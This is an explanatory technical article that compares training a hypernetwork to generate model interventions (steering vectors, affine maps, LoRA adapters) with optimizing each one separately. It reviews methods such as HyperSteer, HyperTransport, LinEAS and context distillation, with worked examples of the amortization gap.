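# Producing many model interventions: training one network to generate them or optimizing each one separately

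## What an intervention is, and two ways to produce one

A trained language model or image generator has a fixed set of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An intervention is a small change to such a model that gives it one new behaviour. It might make an image generator paint in the style of Van Gogh, or let a language model answer questions about a document that is no longer in its prompt. An intervention's target is what it should achieve, and can be a concept, a task description, a document or a single fact. The original weights stay frozen, meaning they are not retrained, so removing the intervention restores the original behaviour.

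Finding one intervention is routine. There are two ways to produce thousands. Per-instance optimization runs a separate optimization for every target. The other way is to train a second network once to take in a description of a target and output the intervention in a single pass. This second network is a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as parameters of another network. Spreading the compute used to train it over many later uses is called amortization.

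### Kinds of intervention

An input passes through a model layer by layer, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate lists are the activations. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the model computes its activations afresh every time. Much of the work consists of steps of the form

h′ = Wh + b

where h is the incoming activation, W a matrix of weights and b a fixed vector called the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this formula to put several kinds of intervention on a common footing.

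A steering vector v is simply added to the result, usually with a multiplier m for its strength, giving Wh + b + mv. Algebraically this is a change to the bias, and it pushes the activation in the same direction whatever the input was. An elementwise affine map goes a little further and also rescales each activation by its own factor. Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransport*, write it as

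a → (1 − λ)a + λ(w ⊙ a + b)

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, w and b are the numbers to find (this b is a new shift, separate from the layer's bias), and λ is a dial from 0 (no change) to 1 (full strength). Setting every entry of w to 1 leaves a + λb, so the added vector is a special case.

The other two kinds change the weights. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter replaces W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension r is the rank, which is often small, such as 8. The adapter contributes BAh, which depends on the input, so its effect can differ between prompts. A direct weight edit replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW need not be low-rank.

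Each of these choices defines an intervention family, the set of changes a method may make. The families differ enormously in size. For one layer with 4,096 numbers coming in and 4,096 going out:

| Intervention | Output of the layer at full strength | Numbers to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added vector | Wh + b + v | 4,096 |
| Elementwise affine map | w ⊙ (Wh + b) + v | 8,192 |
| LoRA adapter, rank 8 | (W + BA)h + b | 65,536 |
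| Direct weight edit | (W + ΔW)h + b | 16,777,216 |

A hypernetwork has to output all of these numbers for every layer it changes, so the intervention's size matters more for a hypernetwork than for a per-target optimizer.

Changes to activations and changes to weights overlap but are not interchangeable. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared the two for the feed-forward part of a transformer layer. For small changes, shifting the incoming activations and changing the weights have nearly the same effect on the output, apart from one term that comes from the last weight matrix. The differences show up once the skip connection enters, the path that carries a layer's input around the computation and adds it back at the end. A weight change in the feed-forward part reworks what that part computes but leaves the carried-over input alone. A change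 to the activations after the addition acts on the sum and cannot easily separate its two components. Neither family contains the other, then. In practice the loss from working on activations alone was small: their method came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average while training 0.04% of the parameters. (Their change depends on the input, so it is richer than a single fixed vector.)

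Stronger interventions degrade the model's output in all of these families. Xu and colleagues varied the multiplier for vectors, LoRA adapters and weight changes on two language models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The models' preference for the target concept first rose roughly in a straight line and then levelled off. Coherence and task-following were best near zero strength and declined from there. An intervention can therefore increase preference for the target concept and still be a bad one, so any sensible measure of quality has to include coherence and task-following too.

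### Two optimization problems

Within a given intervention family, let θ be the numbers that specify one intervention. The loss L(θ; c) is a number that is low when the model with intervention θ behaves as target c specifies. If the target is a concept, the loss might compare the model's activations with those the concept normally produces. If the target is a document, the loss might measure how much the model's answers without the document differ from its answers with the document in the prompt. Training on this second loss is called context distillation.

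Per-instance optimization solves, separately for each target,

θ\*(c) = argmin_θ L(θ; c)

where "argmin" means the value of θ that makes the loss smallest. The usual procedure starts from some initial θ, runs examples through the modified model, computes the loss, and works backwards through the frozen model to find which way to nudge θ. It repeats this until the loss stops falling. A new target means starting again.

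Amortization solves a single problem over many targets:

φ\* = argmin_φ E_c[L(H_φ(c); c)]

Here H_φ is the hypernetwork, φ its weights, and E_c the average over the training targets. Each training step draws a target, runs the hypernetwork to produce an intervention, installs it in the frozen model and measures the loss. It then backpropagates the loss through the frozen model and the intervention to update φ. The individual interventions can be discarded, since only φ carries over between steps. After training, producing an intervention for a new target takes one evaluation of H_φ\*(c) and no gradient steps.

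HyperTransport is a convenient case because it uses the same family of interventions and the same basic form of loss as *LinEAS* (2025), an existing per-target method. Maiorca and colleagues describe each visual concept with 32 sentences and collect a shared set of neutral sentences without the concept. For each neuron, the loss sorts the steered activations and the activations on the concept sentences, then adds up the differences between the two sorted lists. LinEAS adjusts w and b to lower a loss of this form for one concept. HyperTransport instead adjusts a small network that receives an embedding of the sentences (a list of numbers summarizing their meaning) and outputs w and b.

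In the amortized problem, the target appears in the loss and is also the hypernetwork's input, and the form of that input matters. Maiorca and colleagues point out that a network could in principle learn from arbitrary codes, one per concept, but it would then have no basis for handling a new concept. An embedding that places similar concepts near each other provides that basis. Text can also serve as the input. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) generates steering vectors from natural-language prompts, and *SHINE* (2026) turns a passage of text into a LoRA adapter. In *VISTA* (2026), the input is a representation of one person's values, inferred from a few survey answers, and a hypernetwork of 2.4 million parameters outputs a single vector for a frozen Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *vSFT* (2026) notes that when the input is text, people can store and edit adapters as plain language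 and generate the weights only when they need them.

If per-instance optimization reaches θ\*(c), no hypernetwork can achieve a lower loss, because θ\*(c) is by definition the best member of the family for c. That is, L(θ\*(c); c) ≤ L(H_φ(c); c) for every target and every hypernetwork. In practice, the optimizer can get stuck before it reaches θ\*(c), and a loss computed from a few dozen examples is only a proxy for the intervention's actual quality. A hypernetwork may do better on both counts because it is trained on many other targets. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) raises the possibility that, for this reason, an amortized optimizer succeeds where gradient descent on a single problem does poorly.

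### Where the idea came from

Amortization came out of statistics. Many statistical models explain each observation by hidden quantities, and inference means estimating those quantities from the observation. Variational inference does this by optimization. It takes a simple family of probability distributions and adjusts the parameters λ to approximate the distribution of the hidden quantities given the observation. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, contrast repeated gradient steps on λ for each data point with a single evaluation λ ← f(x; φ) of a network that all data points share. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the best-known network of this kind. They trained a "recognition model" together with the statistical model, so that inference no longer needed an iterative procedure for each data point, and called the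 combination a variational autoencoder.

The term "amortized inference" dates from the same years. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used it for algorithms that do computation in advance so that later queries run fast. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) argued that people do something similar. Its subjects answered a complex probability question faster when they had already answered a simpler question contained in it. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) credits the 2014 paper with the term, although the 2013 paper already uses it.

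*Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) traces hypernetworks to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 work, in which a "slow" network produced weight changes for a "fast" one. *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) introduced the modern term and trained both networks together by gradient descent. In one experiment on recognizing handwritten digits, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters generated a block of 12,544 weights, with almost the same accuracy as ordinary training (99.24%, against 99.28%). Much of the appeal was using fewer parameters. Intervention work also uses hypernetworks, but it freezes the main network and gives the hypernetwork a different target each time.

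Amos's tutorial brought these strands together by treating variational autoencoders, learned control policies and several other methods as ways to predict the solution of an optimization problem that recurs with different inputs. For one variational autoencoder, the trained network handled a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly places networks that generate LoRA adapters in Amos's category. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference* (the same title as the 2018 paper), also include in-context learning, where a model reads the task in its prompt without a separate set of task parameters.

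Amos also gives a rule of thumb that networks that predict the whole solution at once tend to work best when the solution varies predictably with the input, the inputs are not too diverse, and the solution has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. An added vector fits this description, but a rank-8 adapter on even one large matrix does not, so the networks that now generate adapters operate far outside the range Amos considered safe.

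AI alignment researchers similarly distinguish direct from amortized optimization. A chess program that searches through possible moves on every turn optimizes directly. A network trained to pick a good move without searching uses amortized optimization, and how well it plays in unfamiliar positions depends on how well its training generalizes.

### A straight line in place of a curve

A small example shows both ways a hypernetwork can fall short. Suppose an intervention is a single number θ, a target is a single number c, and the loss is L(θ; c) = (θ − c²)². The best intervention is then θ\*(c) = c², with a loss of zero.

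Per-instance optimization finds it by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is 2(θ − c²), so with a step size of 1/4, each step halves the remaining error. For c = 2, starting from θ = 0, θ moves through 2, 3 and 3.5 towards 4, and ten steps bring the error below 0.004. For c = 3, the same ten steps bring it below 0.009. The procedure works equally well for any target, but the ten steps have to be run again for each one.

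Now let the hypernetwork be a straight line, H(c) = p + qc, and let the training targets be 0, 1 and 2. The best solutions there are 0, 1 and 4. Minimizing the average loss is ordinary least squares. The targets have mean 1 and the solutions have mean 5/3, so the slope is

q = [(−1)(−5/3) + (0)(−2/3) + (1)(7/3)] / [1 + 0 + 1] = 2

and the intercept is p = 5/3 − 2 = −1/3. The trained hypernetwork is H(c) = −1/3 + 2c.

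| Target c | Best solution c² | Output of the line | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.67 | 1/9 |
| 3 (not in training) | 9 | 5.67 | 100/9 |

The average loss on the training targets is 2/9, the lowest any straight line can achieve. The intervention family contains a perfect solution for each of these targets, but the line misses every solution because it has to fit all the targets at once. This shortfall is the amortization gap, the difference in quality between the best intervention in the family and the one the hypernetwork outputs for the same target. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) defined it for variational autoencoders.

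At target 3 the line fails to generalize: it gives 5.67 instead of 9, and the loss is fifty times the training average. Targets used in training are held-in, targets left out are held-out, and the generalization gap is how much worse the quality is on held-out targets than on held-in ones. Adding 3 to the training set would change the best line to −1 + 3c and cut the loss at 3 from about 11.1 to 1. It would also raise the loss at 0, 1 and 2 to 1 each, because the line has only two parameters to fit all four targets.

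A more flexible hypernetwork removes the error on the training targets but not necessarily the error on unseen ones. The curve c² + c(c − 1)(c − 2) passes exactly through all three training solutions, but at target 3 it gives 15, which is further from the best answer than the straight line's output. Some unseen targets are easy. At c = 1.5 the original line gives 2.67 where the best answer is 2.25, a loss of about 0.17, which is slightly better than its average on the training targets. The line does badly at 3 because 3 lies outside the range of the training targets, where the line diverges from the best answers.

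The choice between the two routes for a real model therefore depends on total compute, quality, and behaviour on unseen targets. HyperTransport provides early evidence on all three. Training its hypernetwork on 618 concepts took about 64 GPU-hours, 2.7 times less than fitting LinEAS to each concept. For only a handful of concepts, fitting each one separately would take less compute. The number of targets at which the two totals are equal is the compute crossover. Maiorca and colleagues also fitted LinEAS individually to 158 concepts held out from the hypernetwork's training. The hypernetwork induced these concepts equally well and preserved the rest of the image nearly as well. However, they came from the same collection of styles, palettes and settings as the training concepts, so they probably resemble target 1.5 more than target 3.

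## Optimizing each intervention separately

How much time a hypernetwork can save depends on the per-instance method it replaces. Fitting one intervention takes from a few seconds to more than ten minutes, and for some methods the tuning afterwards takes longer than the fitting.

### The difference of means

The cheapest steering vector needs no gradient descent. Someone collects texts that express the concept and texts that do not, runs the frozen model on both, and records the activations at one layer for every token (a word or part of a word). The vector is

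w = (mean activation on the concept texts) − (mean activation on the other texts)

The user still has to choose the layer and the strength.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 144 texts per concept. Half were responses that the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept. The other half were ordinary responses from the model under study, and the same ones were used for every concept. Each text cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so the data for one concept cost under a cent.

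AxBench is also the standard benchmark for comparing such methods. It covers the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The concepts range from the Golden Gate Bridge to syntax errors in code, and come from a public list of features that sparse autoencoders found in these models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

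For each concept, the steered model responds to 10 general instructions. A language model then gives each response a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a fluent, relevant response that ignores the concept gets nothing. These are the results at layer 20 on held-in concepts, with instructions that were not in the training data:

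| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Vector, language-modelling loss, random strengths | 0.568 | 0.788 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoRA adapter of rank 4, RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The difference of means steers badly here, although it detects concepts very well. Averaged over models and layers, it ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time. A linear classifier detected concepts equally well but steered even worse, averaging 0.098. So a direction that identifies a concept is not necessarily a good one for steering. Neither method runs the rest of the model with the vector in place, so neither accounts for the vector's effect on the output.

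The sparse autoencoder scores may understate how well the method works. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with supervision, and their results came close to AxBench's LoRA baseline.

### Training a vector through the model

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced alongside the benchmark, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to produce it. Each token i gets a detection score a_i = max(0, h_i · w), where h_i is its activation. The procedure averages the k highest scores in the text, multiplies w by that average, and adds the result to every token's activation. It then minimizes

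−Σ_t log P(y_t | earlier tokens, vector added) + λ Σ a_i (over tokens outside the top k)

The first term is the language-modelling loss, which is low when the steered model assigns high probability to a response y that contains the concept. The second term pushes the remaining detection scores towards zero, so w responds to only a few tokens. If the scores are 0, 3, 1 and 5 and k is 2, the procedure adds 4w everywhere and the penalty is λ × 1.

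Every training step now requires a forward and backward pass through the model, but the score is two to three times that of the difference of means. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng et al., 2026) classifies ReFT-r1 as needing only texts that express the concept. The strength still needs tuning after training.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, kept the single vector but changed how they trained it. Their loss, RePS (reference-free preference steering), uses 72 pairs of responses per concept. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, but only one, y^c, contains the concept. With the vector added, the loss depends on

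Δ⁺ = β · log p(y^c) / |y^c| − log p(y) / |y|

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The weight β is at least 1, and larger when the unsteered model finds the concept response unlikely. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this matters because steering often aims at very improbable text, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. A second quantity, Δ⁻, reverses the preference: it is high when the model favours the ordinary response after the part of the activation that points along w has been removed. Training minimizes −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

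They also drew a random strength at each training step, and training details like this may matter more than the choice of loss. AxBench includes a vector trained on the plain language-modelling loss at one fixed strength, which scored 0.001 on the 2B model and 0.024 on the 9B model. With random strengths and a new search over training settings, Wu, Yu and colleagues got 0.568 and 0.788 from the same kind of vector and loss. Switching to RePS added only 0.04 and 0.10.

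The search over settings took 72 training runs for each combination of loss and intervention family, and 168 on the larger Gemma 3 models. All concepts share the resulting settings, so a new concept does not require another search.

Using a larger intervention family did not reliably improve results. With RePS, a rank-4 LoRA adapter scored higher than the vector on the 2B model but clearly lower on the 9B model, possibly because the adapter needed a more thorough search. Prompting, where a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, still outperformed these interventions on all the larger models. On Gemma-3-27B, it scored 1.547, compared with 1.269 for the RePS vector.

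### Searching for the layer and strength

AxBench fixes the layer in advance and tries 14 strengths for every concept. It picks the strength that scores best on five of the ten instructions and reports its score on the other five. Choosing the strength for a concept therefore requires generating and judging 70 responses, whereas computing the difference of means only requires processing 144 existing texts. Processing existing text is faster than generating it because a model generates its output one token at a time.

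Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that steering vectors often fail because nobody has found the right layer and strength for them. They studied 20 concepts on three models with up to 70 billion parameters. For each concept, they made a vector by averaging 500 activation differences, from 5 pairs of opposing prompts combined with 100 questions. They then searched for the best layer and strength. Each trial generated 100 responses at one layer and strength, and a judge scored them from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence. The search maximized the average of the two scores and used the results so far to choose the next trial.

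The best layer and strength varied a lot between concepts. On Gemma-3-27B, sycophancy worked best at layer 31 with strength 1.5, a professional tone at layer 49 with strength 2, and the Golden Gate Bridge at layer 34 with strength 4.75. A benchmark that uses one layer for every concept can therefore give a vector a low score only because that layer doesn't suit the concept.

Each search had a budget of 50 trials, and on average it took 13.7 to get within 5% of the best score found. Robertson and colleagues reduced this to 8.2 with a statistic that requires no steering. At each layer, they measured how closely the 500 differences agreed in direction at the last token of the prompt, and searched only the 15 layers with the most agreement. This restriction noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

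Excluding development, generating and judging steered responses took about 3,300 GPU-hours, while extracting activations and building the vectors took about 50. The gap would be smaller for an ordinary user, since the experiments repeated the search with different random seeds and several versions of each vector. But a single 50-trial search on Gemma-3-27B, at about four and a half minutes per trial, still takes almost four GPU-hours, whereas building the vectors averaged less than one GPU-hour per model and concept.

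Some concepts stay difficult even with a good search. When the activation differences point in different directions for different questions, their average is a poor compromise. Robertson and colleagues found that concepts with more of this variation tended to reach lower best scores (correlation −0.46). A hypernetwork that outputs one fixed vector per concept would face the same limit.

### Matching activation distributions

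LinEAS makes the strength easier to choose by specifying where the activations should end up. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, fit it to 32 sentences with the target property and 32 without. LinEAS chooses the elementwise affine map so that, at λ = 1, it transforms each neuron's activations on the sentences without the property to have nearly the same distribution as those on the sentences with it.

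The mismatch for one neuron is a one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the neuron's steered activations and y₁, …, yₙ its activations on the target sentences. The squared distance is the lowest average cost of pairing them up:

W² = min over pairings π of (1/n) Σ (x_i − y_π(i))²

With 32 sentences there are about 10³⁵ possible pairings, but there is no need to search them. Take two steered values x₁ ≤ x₂ and two target values y₁ ≤ y₂. Pairing them crosswise instead of in order changes the total cost by

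(x₁ − y₂)² + (x₂ − y₁)² − (x₁ − y₁)² − (x₂ − y₂)² = 2(x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁)

which is never negative. Uncrossing a pair therefore never raises the cost, and repeating this until no crossed pairs remain leaves both lists in sorted order. This is why the loss can simply sort both lists and compare them in order. Sorting just rearranges the numbers, so gradients still pass through to the activations. The sorted pairing is also optimal for absolute differences, which Maiorca and colleagues found worked better than squared ones when they trained HyperTransport.

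Suppose a neuron's activations are 3, 0 and 1 on the neutral sentences and 4, 8 and 2 on the target sentences. Sorted, they are 0, 1, 3 and 2, 4, 8, and the squared distance is (4 + 9 + 25)/3 ≈ 12.7. The best constant shift is the difference of the two means, 10/3, which reduces the distance to about 1.6. Doubling each activation and adding 2 reduces it to zero, so it helps to rescale as well as shift.

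The best scale and shift for a single layer can be computed directly, and an earlier method, Linear-AcT, does this one layer at a time. However, changing one layer also changes the input to every later layer. LinEAS instead trains all the maps together by gradient descent, typically for 1,000 steps, to minimize the total distance over all neurons and layers. In Rodríguez and colleagues' toxicity experiments, LinEAS took 564 seconds per target, Linear-AcT took 16 seconds, and ITI, which adds a vector taken from a linear classifier, took 4 seconds.

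The extra time usually improved results, but not always. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, Gemma-2-2B gave toxic responses 13.4% of the time without steering, 7.8% with Linear-AcT and 4.0% with LinEAS. On DeepSeek-7B, Linear-AcT did slightly better than LinEAS. For image styles, human raters preferred LinEAS in 63% of comparisons between the three methods.

The largest difference came from combining interventions fitted separately for two concepts. Both concepts appeared in the text 19% of the time with a sparse version of LinEAS and about 1% of the time with Linear-AcT, even though Linear-AcT was better at producing a single concept.

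LinEAS still needs some tuning. Training for 100 steps had too little effect, while 10,000 steps gradually damaged the model's general abilities. The choice of layers matters too, although less than for the two faster methods.

### Distilling a document into an adapter

When the target is a document, the usual per-instance method is context distillation into a LoRA adapter. Only the document itself is needed, because language models generate the rest of the training data. First, a model reads the document D and writes questions q₁, …, qₙ about it. The frozen model then answers each question with D in its prompt, in the role of teacher. Finally, a new adapter, which starts with no effect, learns to reproduce these answers without D. Using the formulation in Yan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RoDeL*, the loss can be

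L = (1/N) Σ_j Σ_l KL( p(· | D, q_j, y_j,<l) ‖ p_adapter(· | q_j, y_j,<l) )

where y_j,<l is the part of answer j before token l, and N is the total number of answer tokens. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are equal.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) points out that the teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in their inputs. One copy of the model is therefore enough for both. The implementation in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) switches the adapter off for the teacher and on for the student. Storing the teacher's outputs avoids recomputing them in every pass over the data.

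The generated questions determine much of the quality and most of the cost. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, tested rank-8 adapters on 100 examples from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. The scores are relative to the same model with the passage in its prompt:

| Training questions | Relative score | Seconds per passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test question itself | 0.988 | 9 |
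| 20 generated | 0.506 | 129 |
| 50 generated | 0.601 | 312 |
| 100 generated | 0.650 | 631 |

The first row shows that a rank-8 adapter is large enough to hold the answer to any one question, but the method is not usable because nobody knows the questions in advance. The difficulty is covering all the questions someone might ask, and adding more brings diminishing returns. Going from 50 to 100 questions doubled the time and added five points.

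Yan and colleagues found a similar shortfall with Qwen3.5-4B and rank-16 adapters. On two datasets that require combining facts from several passages, plain context distillation averaged 23.4 on a 0–100 measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The model scored 46.7 with the document in its prompt and 7.0 without it. They then used reinforcement learning to train two more adapters that all documents share, one to write better teacher answers and one to make better use of what each document's adapter stores. This raised the average to 44.2.

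Training the shared adapters took 37 hours on eight GPUs, and each new document still needed its own optimization. This took 34 seconds on average, excluding the time to generate questions, and ranged from 6 seconds for short passages with about 19 questions to almost 14 minutes for long conversations with over 1,100.

In context distillation, researchers usually set the rank, the layers to adapt and the number of passes over the data once for all documents. They do not normally search for a layer and strength after training.

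### Where there is most to save

Amortization saves the most time when the method that works well is also slow. Linear-AcT takes 16 seconds per target, so it can fit 225 targets in an hour. LinEAS can fit about six, and context distillation with 100 questions slightly fewer. Replacing LinEAS with a fast network therefore saves about 35 times as much time per target as replacing Linear-AcT. The difference of means and the closed-form methods for editing single facts are even faster to fit than Linear-AcT, so replacing them saves even less time.

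Much of the work in optimizing a single steering vector can be finding the right layer and strength. A hypernetwork such as HyperSteer avoids this search only if the same layer and strength suit all concepts. If each concept still needs its own search, producing the vectors faster saves little.

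## Networks that output changes to activations

The simplest way to amortize an optimization is to compute one intervention in advance and use it for every input. Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Latent Steering*, tried this on mathematics problems. They wanted a cheaper substitute for LatentSeek, a method that optimizes a model's activations separately for each question and needs several backward passes every time. They had the model attempt 1,500 training problems, sorted the attempts by whether the final answer was right, and took

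v = (mean activation in correct attempts) − (mean activation in incorrect attempts)

at the second-to-last layer. This is the difference of means again, with "solves the problem correctly" as the concept. While the model generates an answer, the method measures at each token how closely the activation h lines up with v. If their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is below 0.1, it replaces h with h + αv. About 30% of tokens get this push.

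The main result is that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with steering solved 91.0% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, at 5.2 seconds each. It solved 75.4% at 47.0 seconds with LatentSeek, and 76.0% at 9.9 seconds with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The vector can't explain the gain, because Egbuna and colleagues also got 91.0% with α = 0, which leaves the activations unchanged. Some other difference between the runs must be responsible. On GSM8K, an easier set of word problems, α = 0.3 beat α = 0 by 90.6% to 76.0%, but ordinary prompting reached 91.0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did worse with steering when it answered in free text and better when it had to use a fixed JSON format, but there was no α = 0 run to test whether the vector caused either change.

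A single vector also applies the same correction to every problem, even if different problems need different ones. In the earlier example with solutions 0, 1 and 4, the best constant output is their mean, 5/3. Its average loss is 26/9, thirteen times the loss of the straight line, whose output varies with the target.

A small network can supply this variation. *Learning to Steer* (2025) uses one to steer language models that also accept images. For each training example, the method appends a pair of contrasting prompts suited to that example and extracts a steering vector from the resulting activations. A two-layer network then learns to predict this vector from the activations on the original prompt, so the contrasting prompts are unnecessary at test time. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) describes a similar approach as amortized optimization. For each activation, its subnetwork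 approximates the direction that separates what the model knows from what it does not. Both methods adapt to the input, but each targets one fixed behaviour. HyperSteer also takes a description of the behaviour as input, so one network can cover thousands of concepts.

### HyperSteer: a vector for each concept and prompt

HyperSteer starts from two pieces of text. One is a steering prompt, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". The other is the user's prompt, such as "Explain how to sort lists of numbers". In the best version, Sun and colleagues compute the steering vector in five steps:

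1. The frozen base model, Gemma 2, processes the user's prompt up to layer 20, which gives one activation per token.
2. The steering prompt enters the hypernetwork. This is a trainable copy of the base model without its last few layers. It keeps 22 of 26 layers for the 2-billion-parameter model and 34 of 42 for the 9-billion one.
3. In every layer of the hypernetwork, cross-attention brings in information from the layer-20 activations.
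4. After the last layer, a small feed-forward network converts the activation at the steering prompt's final token into a vector Δ.
5. The base model adds Δ to its layer-20 activations at every token position and generates its response.

Attention is the operation by which tokens in a transformer exchange information. Each token i that collects information has a query q_i, and each token j that supplies it has a key k_j and a value u_j. Token i receives

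Σ_j softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d) u_j

where d is the length of the query and softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In ordinary self-attention, all three come from the same text. In HyperSteer's cross-attention, the queries come from the steering prompt, and the keys and values come from the base model's activations on the user's prompt.

Each training example contains a steering prompt, a user prompt and a response that GPT-4o-mini wrote to satisfy both. Training minimizes the language-modelling loss on that response. About 16,000 steering prompts, each paired with 72 user prompts, give more than a million examples.

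Sun and colleagues compared this design with two simpler ones. In one, the hypernetwork receives only the steering prompt, so it outputs the same vector whatever the user asks. In the other, it receives both prompts as text but no activations from the base model. The AxBench scores were:

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HyperSteer, steering prompt only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
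| HyperSteer, both prompts as text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

The steering-prompt-only version is the fairest comparison with per-concept vectors, because both add one fixed direction per concept. On held-in concepts, it matched ReFT-r1's score of 0.509 on the 2B model and beat ReFT-r1's 0.630 on the 9B model. The better-trained RePS vectors scored higher than both, with 0.606 on the 2B model and 0.892 on the 9B model. Sharing a network across concepts therefore gave no clear advantage by itself. Most of HyperSteer's lead came from using the user's prompt. On the 2B model, cross-attention added 0.230 on held-in concepts and 0.235 on held-out ones.

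It isn't clear why seeing the user's prompt helps so much. Part of the reason could be that the steering-prompt-only version outputs vectors of length 1, with one strength per concept set in a separate step, while the other two versions can choose a different length for every prompt. But the version that takes both prompts as text can also vary the length, and it gained only 0.035 on held-in concepts. Cross-attention doesn't seem to transfer much detail from the user's prompt either. The steering prompt's tokens mostly attend to the same one or few tokens of the user's prompt, and the vectors for one concept stay similar from prompt to prompt.

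In a test on ten concepts with the 2B model, starting the hypernetwork from random weights instead of a copy of the base model lowered the held-in score from 0.733 to 0.601 and the held-out score from 0.623 to 0.582. Cutting the hypernetwork from 20 layers to 2 lowered the score by 0.026 on held-in concepts and 0.074 on held-out ones. With so few concepts, the smaller differences could be noise.

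For the 2B model, this design uses a hypernetwork of 2.6 billion parameters to produce a vector of 2,304 numbers. Much of the hypernetwork's size is needed to interpret the concept from raw text.

### HyperTransport: scales and shifts for an image generator

HyperTransport uses CLIP to interpret its input. CLIP maps images and text into a shared space where a picture and its description lie close together. It stays frozen, and the part that is trained has only 5.9 million parameters for DMD2 and 4.7 million for Nitro-1-PixArt, two image generators that produce a picture in a single step.

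To make an intervention for Van Gogh's style, the method averages the CLIP embeddings of 32 sentences that describe the style and compresses the result to 256 numbers. It then produces scales w and shifts b for every normalization layer in the generator. DMD2 has 256 such layers. A separate output network for each layer would be large, so Maiorca and colleagues use the same small decoder for every layer. Its input is the 256 concept numbers and 256 learned numbers that identify which layer's parameters to produce. For DMD2, the decoder processes 512 such inputs, two per layer, in one pass that takes about a quarter of a second.

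Training minimizes the sorted-activation loss described earlier. At each step, Maiorca and colleagues draw two samples of a concept's sentences, one for the network's input and one for the target activations. They tried a more elaborate transformer-style network that processes the 32 sentences individually, but it made no meaningful difference.

The table below gives the scores on the 158 held-out concepts, with LinEAS and Linear-AcT fitted separately to each concept. Concept fidelity is the image's CLIP similarity to a description of the concept, and input fidelity is its CLIP similarity to the original prompt. There is a trade-off between the two, because ignoring the concept keeps input fidelity high, while applying the style so strongly that it overwhelms the picture raises concept fidelity.

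| Method | DMD2, concept | DMD2, input | Nitro, concept | Nitro, input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.204 | 0.467 | 0.213 | 0.440 |
| Prompting | 0.262 | 0.446 | 0.261 | 0.416 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.322 | 0.355 | 0.265 | 0.391 |
| LinEAS | 0.278 | 0.431 | 0.264 | 0.398 |
| HyperTransport | 0.280 | 0.416 | 0.266 | 0.390 |

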